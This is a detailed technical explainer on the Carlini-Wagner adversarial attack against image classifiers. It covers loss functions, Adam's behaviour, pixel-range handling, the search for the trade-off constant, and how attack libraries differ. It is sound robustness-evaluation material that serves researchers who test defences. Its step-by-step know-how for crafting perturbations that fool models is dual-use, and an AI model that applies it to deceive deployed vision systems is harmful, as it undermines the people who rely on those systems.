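An untargeted attack usually maximises the cross-entropy of the correct class y. The gradient of this loss vanishes at the start when the model is confident and right, because its weights add up to 1 − Fᵧ, which is then close to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a defended CIFAR-10 model. Nearly every entry of the model's gradient was exactly zero in the computer's arithmetic, and projected gradient descent achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant leaves every label unchanged, but made the attack much more effective. The model had looked robust largely because its logits were big. Defensive distillation, a training method that enlarges the logits, made earlier attacks fail in a similar way.

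A large loss on the correct class does not guarantee a wrong answer either. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) compares two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image:

- In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the loss is 1.196, but the model still classifies the image correctly.
- In the second, the correct class has a higher probability, 34.74%, and the loss is only 1.057, but the model gets the label wrong.

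In the first version, the rest of the probability is spread over several classes, none above 30.25%. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) calls it class drift when an attack takes probability away from the correct class without directing it to any particular other class. The untargeted logit margin, Zᵧ − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}, avoids drift because it always compares the correct class with the highest-scoring other class.

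An optimiser that finds the highest possible cross-entropy can still miss an adversarial example within the budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a two-dimensional case with an L2 budget of 0.8, in which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8) and leaves the label correct. The perturbation that does best on the margin is about (0.57, 0.57), which has the same length and changes the label.

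### The confidence parameter

Carlini and Wagner build their final loss on f₆, with one addition:

f(x + δ) = max(max{Z(x + δ)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x + δ)ₜ, −κ)

In the shorter notation this is max(m, −κ). The confidence parameter κ is the amount by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit before the loss stops decreasing. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0, which gives f₆, when they want the shortest perturbation. A positive κ gives a longer perturbation, but the model misclassifies the perturbed input more confidently, and that input is more likely to fool other models.

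In the linear example with m = 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, setting κ to 3 requires the margin to fall from 2 to −3 instead of to zero. The shortest perturbation becomes (0.6, 0.8), and its length rises from 0.4 to 1.0. If m were the difference between the two logits of a two-class model, a lead of 3 would give the target a probability of 0.95.

The larger lead also requires a larger c. With the squared norm, c must be at least 0.4 for the minimiser to reach (0.6, 0.8), compared with 0.16 for the boundary. At c = 0.2, the minimiser has length 0.5 and a lead of only 0.5, although κ is 3. The label is already wrong and f is negative, so if the attacker accepts the smallest c for which f is at most zero, setting κ to 3 changes nothing here. To obtain the full lead, the attacker has to test for f = −κ.

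Cross-entropy works poorly for this purpose because its gradient shrinks once the model is confident in the target. Ozbulak and colleagues found that cross-entropy could not raise the target's logit beyond a certain level, whereas losses based on logits could. They consider this the main advantage of Carlini and Wagner's loss.

The formula also assumes that the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, built networks for which this is false. Each class has a random codeword of 128 numbers, and the network's answer is the class whose codeword is closest to its output. Carlini and Wagner's standard untargeted attack left such a network with an accuracy of at least 97.5% on MNIST, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary network. Much of that apparent robustness may exist only because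 the attack's loss did not measure success. Saito and Roy therefore replaced the logits in f with distances to the codewords, so that f is again zero exactly when the network gives the target class. They report that their networks were still more robust than ordinary ones against the adapted attack.

### Logits have no fixed scale

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 changes none of its labels, so the closest adversarial example stays the same. But it also multiplies the margin and its gradient by 100, so the attacker needs a c 100 times smaller. The meaning of κ changes too, because a lead of 3 that is a firm misclassification for one model is negligible for another whose logits run into the hundreds. Croce and Hein add that extreme scaling could, in principle, hide the gradient of the logit margin as it hides that of the cross-entropy.

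Their remedy is the difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the margin by another difference of logits:

DLR = −(Zᵧ − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here Z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and Z₍₃₎ is the third highest. The attacker maximises the ratio, which lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and is positive once it is wrong. The ratio does not change when every logit is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, give a ratio of −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying these logits by 100 leaves the ratio at −0.5, but increases the correct class's lead from 2 to 200 and its probability from 0.87 to a number that a computer rounds to 1.

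The ratio needs at least three classes. For a chosen wrong class t, replacing the numerator by Zᵧ − Zₜ fails when t has the third-highest logit, because the numerator and denominator are then equal and the ratio stays at −1. Croce and Hein therefore use Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2 as the denominator. The resulting ratio is positive whenever the target has a higher logit than the correct class, even if a third class has a higher logit than both. A positive value is therefore enough to show a misclassification, but not to meet Carlini and Wagner's rule for a targeted attack.

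Croce and Hein tested the three losses in fixed-budget L∞ attacks on 43 defended models. When the attack used a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, the models' average accuracy was 54.00% against cross-entropy, 49.46% against the logit margin and 48.53% against the ratio. On individual models, the margin did up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better. Under L2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference. Rony and colleagues have since adapted the ratio to minimum-norm attacks by reversing its sign and requiring it to be negative, instead of using the usual condition on the logit margin.

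Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) return to probabilities in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They maximise the difference between the highest probability of any wrong class and that of the correct class, which is the untargeted counterpart of q. Across 29 robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they found this loss more effective than the logit margin, the ratio or cross-entropy. The result seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner's because the attacks differ. Xie and colleagues work within a fixed budget, so the loss has no distance term to balance. They also use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient moves the image as far as a large one unless it rounds to zero. The objection to probabilities is therefore strongest when a fixed c weighs the loss against the distance.

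Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, go further by separating the two jobs of f. Their minimum-norm attack uses the sign of the logit margin to decide whether a perturbation has succeeded, but it can take its gradient from any differentiable loss. For each model, they choose the combination of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule that gives the smallest median perturbation. On 12 robust models, this produced smaller perturbations than the competing attacks, although the gain comes from tuning all three components, not just the loss.

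## How Adam searches for the perturbation

After choosing a loss and a value of c, the attacker must minimise the weighted sum. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS for this. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam* for training machine-learning models. In an attack, Adam changes the image's pixels instead of the model's weights. An outer search tries several values of c, and Adam runs separately for each one.

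### The inner loop

Carlini (2016) published the L2 attack as a Python program, *l2_attack.py*. For each c, the program starts from the original image, with δ = 0, and repeats these steps up to 10,000 times:

1. Run the network on x + δ to obtain the logits (the forward pass).
2. Compute the loss f from the logits and the squared distance ‖δ‖² from the pixels, and add them with weight c on the loss.
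3. Backpropagate to the input, which gives the gradient of the sum with respect to δ (the backward pass).
4. Give the gradient to Adam, which changes δ by one step.
5. Check the logits from step 1. If they show a success with a shorter perturbation than any earlier one, store that image.

In step 5, the program subtracts κ from the target's logit before finding the highest logit. When κ is positive, it counts a success only if the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ.

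The program can attack many images at once by adding up their objectives. The attacks stay independent because each image's pixels affect only its own part of the sum and Adam updates each pixel separately. Each new c starts a new run, with δ and Adam's internal averages reset to zero. By default the program tries nine values of c, which takes up to 90,000 forward and backward passes per image. A check that is off by default ends a run early if the summed objective has fallen by less than 0.01% over a tenth of the iterations.

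### Adam's update

Adam keeps two moving averages for every coordinate, one of the gradient g and one of its square. At iteration k it computes

u ← β₁ · u + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

û = u / (1 − β₁ᵏ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵏ)

δ ← δ − α · û / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

α is the learning rate, and all operations apply to each coordinate separately. Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and α = 0.001 as defaults. Carlini raises α to 0.01 and keeps the other defaults. With these values, u reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects this bias. At the first iteration, for example, u is 0.1 · g, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9 gives g.

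The ratio û/√v̂ is usually between −1 and 1, so a coordinate rarely moves by more than about α in one step. Kingma and Ba give one exception, which occurs when a coordinate's gradient becomes nonzero after being zero for a long time. The step can then reach (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times α, which is about 3.2α with the default settings.

### Why only the ratio of the two terms matters

Multiplying the whole objective by 10 multiplies both û and √v̂ by 10, so the factor cancels in Adam's update. Only the ratio between the loss and distance terms, which c sets, matters. Szegedy's convention, which puts the weight on the distance, would therefore give almost the same path under Adam as Carlini and Wagner's.

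Plain gradient descent, which moves δ by −α · g, does not have this property. In the linear example, where the margin is 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, its first step with c = 100 would be (3, 4), more than twelve times as long as the shortest successful perturbation. The attacker would need a different learning rate for each c, whereas with Adam the same learning rate can work even when the outer search tries values of c that differ by orders of magnitude.

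The constant 10⁻⁸ spoils the cancellation when the gradient is extremely small, as can happen with the probability loss f₄. If a gradient of length 2⁻²⁰ is spread evenly over 784 pixels, each entry is about 3 · 10⁻⁸. At c = 0.001, the starting value in Carlini's program, the entries shrink to about 3 · 10⁻¹¹, and Adam's first step is only 0.3% of the learning rate. Losses based on logits normally have much larger gradients.

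### The first step and the overshoot

The gradient of the squared distance is 2δ, which is zero at the start, so the first gradient comes entirely from the loss. At the first iteration û equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so every coordinate moves by about α in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam's first step is in effect a fast gradient sign step of size 0.01.

In the linear example, Adam's first step is (0.01, 0.01) for any ordinary c. The best direction is along (0.24, 0.32), so Adam starts about 8 degrees off. The error is larger with more pixels. If the weights of a linear margin follow a normal distribution, a step of equal size in every coordinate is about 37 degrees off, and continuing in that direction to the boundary would give a perturbation about 25% longer than the shortest one.

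The first step can also be far too long. Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes 268,203 input values, and moving each of them by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 5.2. Their final perturbations for random targets have an average L2 distance of 0.96. The search may therefore go well past the closest adversarial example and have to move back toward it.

Only the distance term can bring δ back to the boundary, and it starts to act after the first step. With c = 1 in the linear example, Adam moves almost straight along the diagonal and reaches the boundary near (0.29, 0.29) after about 30 steps. The hinge loss is flat beyond this point, but u still contains the earlier gradients, so δ keeps growing for about 15 more steps, to a length of 0.48. The distance term then shortens δ, which returns to the boundary soon after step 70, near (0.27, 0.30), closer to the solution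 than the first crossing. The first pixel has come back further than the second because its earlier gradients were smaller, so Adam divides by a smaller √v̂.

When δ crosses the boundary again, the attack fails and the hinge pushes δ back out. This keeps happening, and as the gradient changes sign, its positive and negative values partly cancel in û but not in v̂, so the steps tend to get shorter. Kingma and Ba describe this shrinking near an optimum as a form of automatic annealing.

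A much larger c slows the return to the boundary. With c = 100, the path to the boundary is practically the same, but the gradients along it are about a hundred times larger. They stay in v for hundreds of iterations, and the distance term's gradient is tiny by comparison. The perturbation grows to a length of about 0.55 and returns to the boundary only at about step 1,100. In theory, the hinge gives the same minimum for every c above 0.16, but Adam takes about fifteen times as long to return with c = 100.

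The last iterate may not be adversarial, or may have a larger perturbation than an earlier adversarial iterate. Storing the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation avoids both problems and takes almost no extra computation, since the program has already computed the logits. But Cinà and colleagues found that many attack implementations return only the last image. Their benchmark monitors every call to the model and itself keeps the best adversarial example, so this mistake does not distort its rankings.

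### Three ways to keep pixels in range

L-BFGS can enforce the box constraint directly, but Adam cannot. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to add it.

#### Projection

The attacker takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel to between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, which carries past gradients into the current step, because clipping changes the image but not the optimiser's averages. For example, if the gradient has pushed a pixel upwards for a long time, the pixel has reached 1, and the gradient then reverses at the same strength, the pixel stays at 1 for six more iterations because the update u changes sign only on the seventh.

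*TACO* (2024), which optimises camouflage patterns that hide trucks from object detectors, similarly argues that when many pixels leave the valid range, clipping them after each update can erase gradient information and slow convergence. Strictly speaking, clipping discards only the part of the update that went outside the range. It does not erase the next gradient, because the attacker computes that gradient at the clipped image, which is valid.

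#### Clipping inside the objective

Here the attacker lets x + δ leave the range but replaces f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). The optimiser's variables then change only through its own steps, which solves the problem with momentum. However, pixels at 1.03 and 1.04 both count as 1, so the derivative of the loss with respect to such a pixel is zero. Carlini and Wagner note that gradient descent can get stuck in such a flat spot, even if a lower pixel value would help.

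In their formula, the clipping applies only to f. The squared distance still has a gradient of 2δ, which pulls the pixel back towards its original value, so the pixel is not permanently stuck. But this gradient can be small compared with the earlier gradients in v, and the pixel then returns slowly, as in the example with c = 100.

#### The tanh change of variables

The third method replaces δ by a new variable w, with one entry per pixel:

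x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel and Adam can change w freely without clipping. To start at the original image, the attacker sets w to arctanh(2x − 1).

A small change in w moves a pixel of value p by 2p(1 − p) times that change. This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and approaches zero at either end of the range. At exactly 0 or 1, w would be infinite, so Carlini multiplies the centred pixel values, which run from −0.5 to 0.5, by 1.999999 instead of 2 before taking the arctanh. The table shows how far a step of 0.01 in w moves different pixels.

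| Pixel value | Starting w | Change in the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.0018 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 7.60 | 0.000000005 |

Pixels near black or white therefore change very slowly. A pure black or white pixel takes about 530 full steps to change by 0.01, and most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black.

Adam removes part of this handicap. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w also contains the factor 2p(1 − p), which multiplies the gradients of the distance and the loss equally. Adam's division by √v̂ largely cancels this factor, so it barely reduces the step in w and slows the pixel only once. Under plain gradient descent, the factor reduces both the step in w and the resulting change in the pixel. For the same pixel gradient, a pixel at 0.5 then moves about 640 times as far as one at 0.99, compared with 25 times under Adam.

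Other functions could also keep pixels in range. *Daedalus* (2019), an attack on object detectors, considers the sigmoid and the arctangent but chooses tanh because it generally gives larger gradients, which should speed up convergence. Tanh differs from the sigmoid only in scale, since (tanh(w) + 1)/2 is the sigmoid of 2w. With Adam, switching from the sigmoid to tanh has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The arctangent is a worse choice near the ends of the range, where its slope is much smaller than that of tanh, by a factor of about 60 at a pixel value of 0.99.

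The same idea works for a fixed-budget attack. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) first computes the lowest and highest change that keeps each pixel within both the valid range and the L∞ budget. A scaled tanh then maps w into that interval, so neither clipping operation is needed.

### Does the change of variables help?

Carlini and Wagner ran all three methods with Adam on MNIST. The table gives the mean L2 distance with their best loss, f₆. Every attack succeeded.

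| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective gave perturbations 12% to 24% longer than tanh did. Projection did as well as tanh on the easiest targets and slightly better on the others, despite the warning about momentum. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh for their final L2 attack. Their results favour tanh over clipping inside the objective, but not over projection.

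Later evidence is less favourable to tanh. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, recombined them into 576 untargeted attacks, and ran these on seven datasets. They then tested many hypotheses that one component was better than another under a given condition. All 86 statistically significant results about the change of variables went against it. On MNIST, the L∞ attacks that used it were visibly worse than the rest.

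A plausible cause is that pixels near 0 and 1 change slowly under tanh. Four of the seven datasets describe websites, network traffic or computer memory instead of images, and such features often take values at the ends of their range. The experiment also combined tanh with many losses and optimisers that Carlini and Wagner never used, so it does not show that their attack would improve without tanh. Still, an attacker has good reason to prefer clipping after each step.

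### Speed and the number of iterations

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged substantially faster. In 92% of cases, it came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations. They ran 10,000 iterations anyway for completeness, which presumably also covers most of the remaining 8%. The optimum here must mean the best result the optimiser eventually reached, since nobody knows the true minimum for these networks.

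Sheatsley and colleagues also call Adam superior to the other optimisers, though its lead in their results is modest. Of 503 significant comparisons, 50% favoured Adam, 33% plain gradient descent and 16% a momentum method with an adaptive step size. Most of their attacks converged in fewer than 100 iterations, but all were untargeted and so could stop at the nearest wrong class.

A low iteration limit can make a model look more robust than it is. Carlini notes in the program's comments that too few iterations require a large learning rate and produce poor results, while a smaller learning rate is slower but more accurate. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) list both settings as parameters users can change, and describe the attack as powerful but often much slower than others.

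Some libraries encourage much shorter runs. In *Torchattacks*, a collection of attacks for PyTorch, Kim (2020) gives an example call with a single c of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 steps. Each step moves w by at most about 0.01, so w can change by only about 1 in total. A pixel that starts at 0.5 can reach 0.88, but one that starts at 0.99 cannot fall below about 0.93. If a pure black pixel started at a w of −7.60, as in Carlini's program, 100 steps would change it by less than 0.00001. A failed attack with these settings is therefore weak evidence that no small adversarial perturbation exists.

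### Random starting points

Even with enough iterations, Adam may settle in a local minimum far from the closest adversarial example. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. They draw each point uniformly from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

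In hundreds of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. For a 784-pixel image, half of the points in a ball of radius r are more than 0.999r from the centre. A new run therefore starts about as far from the image as the best known adversarial example, but in a random direction. The distance term also has a gradient from the first step, unlike in a run that starts at δ = 0.

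Carlini and Wagner do not report separately how much the extra starts improve the result, and Carlini's program leaves them out. Sheatsley and colleagues tested a simpler version, a single random change to the image before the attack begins. This random change was preferable in 51 of 83 significant comparisons, but it works poorly for L0 attacks because changing every pixel uses up most of the budget.

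### Rounding to 256 levels

Adam treats a pixel as a real number, but an ordinary image file stores each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this restriction during the search and round 255 · (x + δ) to the nearest whole number afterwards. The original pixels already have whole-number values, so rounding erases any change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1.

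Rounding matters most for large images, where the attack can spread a perturbation very thinly. The average L2 distance for random targets on Inception v3 is 0.96, which is a change of only 0.0019 per value if spread evenly over all 268,203 values. Rounding would remove such a perturbation. Real perturbations are uneven, so their larger entries survive, but losing the smaller ones can be enough to restore the original label. For CIFAR-10, the average distance of 0.33, spread evenly, is about one and a half levels per value.

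When rounding undoes the attack, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, moving only between whole-number levels. They report that this search never failed. They count an attack as successful only if the rounded image fools the model. Earlier researchers could mostly ignore rounding because their perturbations were larger. A fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels.

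Carlini's program returns unrounded images, so anyone who saves its results as ordinary image files has to round them and check the labels again. Papernot and colleagues point out that some perturbations fool a model that accepts 32-bit numbers but are too small for 8-bit pixels to represent. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes an option to round during the search instead, for the attack it introduces. If the attacker rounds the image at every iteration before checking its label, each stored success is already a valid image.

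## Finding the trade-off constant

In theory, c only has to exceed the problem's Lagrange multiplier, but the attacker does not know this value in advance and must search for a suitable c.

### Too small and too large

Carlini and Wagner attacked MNIST images using the logit margin f₆ and values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, though the perturbations were then longer. They say the curves for the other losses look similar, which is hard to reconcile with the average constant of 10⁶ that they report for the probability loss f₄.

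The linear example explains the failures at small c but not the longer perturbations at large c. With the hinge loss, the example's exact minimiser is the same for every c from 0.16 upwards, although a large c changes the path the optimiser takes.

Just short of the boundary in the linear example, the gradients of the two terms have similar lengths when c is 0.2. When c is 100, the gradient of the weighted hinge is 625 times as long as that of the distance, so the distance term has almost no influence until the label changes. With a linear margin, this doesn't change the gradient's direction, because both terms act along the same line. In a deep network, the margin's gradient changes direction as the image changes, and the direction that lowers the loss fastest may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner describe such steps as overly greedy. If the perturbation crosses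 the boundary far from the original image, the distance term may only shorten it to a nearby local minimum. Adam also takes longer to return to the boundary after crossing it when c is large, as in the linear run with c = 100.

Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend the smallest c for which the result has f ≤ 0, so that the optimiser reduces both terms together instead of one after the other. They compared this choice with the best c they found for each image. The perturbation's length was within 5% of the shortest in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The rule is a good approximation, but in almost a third of cases another c gave a noticeably shorter perturbation.

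### Multiply by ten, then bisect

Carlini's program multiplies c by ten after every failure until a run succeeds. From then on, it tries the midpoint between the largest c that has failed and the smallest that has succeeded. If the first value succeeds, the lower limit is still zero, so the program halves c.

The table shows this search on the linear example, starting at 0.01 and assuming that each run finds the exact minimum.

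| Run | c | Length of the minimiser | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | no |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.250 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0.400 | yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.400 | yes |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.400 | yes |
| 6 | 0.2125 | 0.400 | yes |
| 7 | 0.15625 | 0.391 | no |
| 8 | 0.184375 | 0.400 | yes |
| 9 | 0.1703 | 0.400 | yes |

The last value is about 6% above the true threshold of 0.16. If the search starts from the program's own starting value of 0.001, it needs one more run to find the right order of magnitude and ends at 0.184.

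Carlini notes in a comment that the starting value does not matter if the number of runs is large. With only nine runs, though, a starting value of 0.001 limits the constant to 100,000, a tenth of the average constant for f₄. When Carlini and Wagner compared the seven losses, they used 20 steps of binary search instead of nine.

The program stores the best result across all the runs, so it keeps the result from a larger c if that happens to be better than the result from the smallest successful c.

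The program also counts a run as successful if any iterate fooled the model, even if the final one did not. This can mislead the search on large images, where Adam's first few steps may overshoot the boundary at almost any c. The program then keeps lowering c, although the distance term may already be strong enough to pull the perturbation back to the side where the attack fails. Such a run can still be useful, because the perturbation may pass close to the boundary on its way back.

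Bisection assumes that if one c succeeds, every larger c succeeds too. This holds for exact minimisers but not necessarily for Adam. If a run fails because Adam gets stuck, the program raises the lower limit and never tries a smaller c again.

### Stopping a run early

Carlini's program has an optional early-stopping check, which takes place every 1,000 steps by default. If the objective falls by less than 0.01%, the program ends the run and moves on to the next c.

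Other versions also use early stopping, but with different settings. The attack in the AdverTorch library, Royal Bank of Canada's *carlini_wagner.py* (2018), stops by default if the objective falls by less than 0.0001% between checks. The MindArmour library, in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*, checks at intervals of one-twentieth of the run.

In Carlini's program, the check sums the objectives in a batch, so a few improving images can keep the whole batch running. If the sum stalls, every image stops, even those that could still improve. The check also compares the first sum with a million, so a batch of 1,000 images with an average margin above 10 would stop immediately if c were 100 for all of them.

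### The best c differs between images

In their paper on the decoupled direction and norm attack, Rony and colleagues recorded the best c that the full search found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of about 65,000. A fixed c of 1 would be about 2,000 times too large for an image at the lower end and 32 times too small for one at the upper end.

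They also found that adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples generated during training, often need a higher c. The linear formula for the multiplier may explain why. If the starting margin is m₀ and the shortest successful perturbation has length d, the multiplier for the squared distance is 2d²/m₀, so a defence that doubles d without changing m₀ quadruples the c that the attacker needs. If an evaluation uses the same c for the defended and undefended models, the attack may fail more often on the defended one partly because c is too small, and the evaluation would then overstate the benefit of the defence.

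### The cost of the full search

Rony and colleagues ran the full search, with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, as an untargeted attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. They used early stopping and one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

| Dataset | Average gradient computations | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 857 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 1,793 seconds |
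| ImageNet | 21,309 | 127,756 seconds |

The CIFAR-10 images formed a single batch, and 36,009 steps is exactly nine runs averaging 4,001 steps each, which would fit if every run stopped early at a check. Early stopping saved even more on ImageNet, but the attack still took over 35 hours, or about two minutes per image. At the same speed, all 90,000 steps would have taken more than six days.

Targeted attacks multiply the computing time by the number of target classes. Rony and colleagues tested their own method against 100 target classes for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. At the speed they measured for untargeted attacks, the full Carlini and Wagner search would have taken about 148 days on the same task. They instead compared their results with the distances that Carlini and Wagner had published. The full search is also too slow for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples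 at every training step.

### What shorter searches lose

Rony and colleagues also tried two shorter versions, each limited to 100 steps in total. One used a single c for all 100 steps, and the other tried four values of c with 25 steps each. The table gives the mean L2 distance of the successful untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | Full search | One c, 100 steps | Four values of c, 25 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
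| MNIST | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.173 | 0.192 |
| ImageNet | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

On ImageNet, the version with one c took 287 seconds instead of 127,756, but its perturbations were more than twice as long. Trying four values more than tripled the length. Every attack on ImageNet succeeded, so the success rate does not reflect the longer perturbations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the shortcuts lengthened the perturbations by only 12% to 25%.

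These figures are favourable to the shortcuts because, for each dataset, Rony and colleagues tested five learning rates and seven starting or fixed values of c, then reported the combination with the smallest median distance. Someone who uses a library's default c will probably do worse.

The shortcuts fall further behind the full search when the target is difficult. For the hardest target class of each MNIST image, the single c succeeded in 31.7% of cases. Trying four values raised this to 69.9%, but the mean distance was 5.01, compared with 2.54 for the full search, which always succeeded. With so few steps, the attacker must choose between testing more values of c and giving each run enough time to shorten the perturbation.

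### Different attacks under one name

Libraries offer quite different procedures as the "C&W" attack. These are some of their default settings:

| Program | Values of c | Steps for each | Learning rate | First c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Royal Bank of Canada (AdverTorch) | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| MindSpore (MindArmour) | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
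| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 0.01 | 1 |

ARES, another library of attacks, allows 800 steps in total, less than 1% of Carlini's maximum. If it changes c in the same way as Carlini's program, its four runs on the linear example would end with c at 0.55, more than three times the threshold. In that case c could also never exceed 10, although some of the MNIST images needed 32.

#### Torchattacks

Torchattacks leaves out the search because, according to its documentation, it takes too long. Kim describes c as a hyperparameter and says that a larger c produces a stronger adversarial example. A larger c makes success more likely, but it can also make the perturbation longer. The library's instructions suggest combining runs with several fixed values of c. They call this binary search, but it is a search over a fixed list, since the result of one run does not determine the next c.

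Torchattacks also returns the original image when an attack fails, so a user who averages the distances without removing failed attacks counts each one as a perturbation of length zero. The code lacks Carlini's safeguard for pixels at exactly 0 or 1, so the attack can never change these pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image.

Cinà and colleagues compared five libraries' versions of the L2 attack on CIFAR-10. They allowed each version 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, including any used to search for c. Their optimality score compares an attack with the smallest perturbations that any attack in the benchmark found, over a range of perturbation sizes. A score of 100 means the attack always matched those smallest perturbations. The table gives the scores, with success rates in brackets.

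| Library | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 (100%) | 94.4 (99.9%) |
| Foolbox | 95.8 (100%) | 94.4 (100%) |
| CleverHans | 95.5 (100%) | 95.5 (99.2%) |
| ART | 84.8 (99.5%) | 68.8 (61.2%) |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 (100%) | 84.4 (72.9%) |

The results for Torchattacks are consistent with a fixed c that is too large for many images on the undefended model and too small for about a quarter of them on the defended one. Its stopping rule, which ends the run whenever the objective is higher than at the previous check, probably contributes too. On the undefended model, its runs averaged only 201 steps. ART's lower scores come instead from computing the gradients of the two logits separately, which uses up the budget faster.

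A fixed c is not always worse when the budget is this small. On two other defended models, Torchattacks had the highest and second-highest scores of the five, perhaps because it did not divide its steps among several values of c. It still failed on 27% and 49% of the images, while Foolbox failed on less than 1% for both models.

#### A case from vision-language models

In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether models that answer questions about images are more sensitive to changes in an image if they first crop the relevant part. One of their tests is a "C&W" attack on the image encoder, which turns the image into a vector called an embedding. The attack has no wrong class to aim for, so they replace the logit margin with the mean squared difference between the original and perturbed embeddings. They fix c at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5, one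 for each level of severity, and do not search for it.

The algorithm as printed would leave the image unchanged. It minimises c times the embedding difference plus the squared pixel distance, and both terms are already zero at the original image. The aim stated in the text is to change the embedding as much as possible with small pixel changes, so the embedding term should have a minus sign. Even then, its gradient is zero at the original image, so the attack needs a small random change or a rounding error to start. The experiments must have differed from the printed algorithm, because one model's accuracy on scanned receipts fell from 34.8% to 2.0%.

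The severity levels also change the learning rate and the number of steps. Level 2 allows 200 steps of 0.001, so w can change by about 0.2 in total. Level 5, the highest severity, allows 500 steps of 0.0001, for a total of about 0.05. A mid-grey pixel can therefore change by about 0.1 at level 2 but only 0.025 at level 5, even though c is ten times larger at level 5.

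## Penalising other distances

A penalty method uses the distance only through its gradient, so an attacker can replace the squared L2 distance with any other distance that has a useful gradient. Projection-based attacks are less flexible because, as Rony and colleagues point out, they depend on the geometry of a particular norm. But even with a penalty method, L∞, L0 and L1 each need a different remedy because they all lack a useful gradient somewhere.

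### L∞: one pixel at a time

Carlini and Wagner first tried to minimise ‖δ‖∞ + c · f(x + δ), with very poor results. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest entry of δ, so its gradient is zero for all the others. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The norm term shrinks only the first change, while the loss term may keep increasing the second. After the next step the second change may be larger, and the norm term then shrinks only that one. The optimiser can oscillate like this for a long time with almost no progress.

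Their solution is to penalise every entry above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

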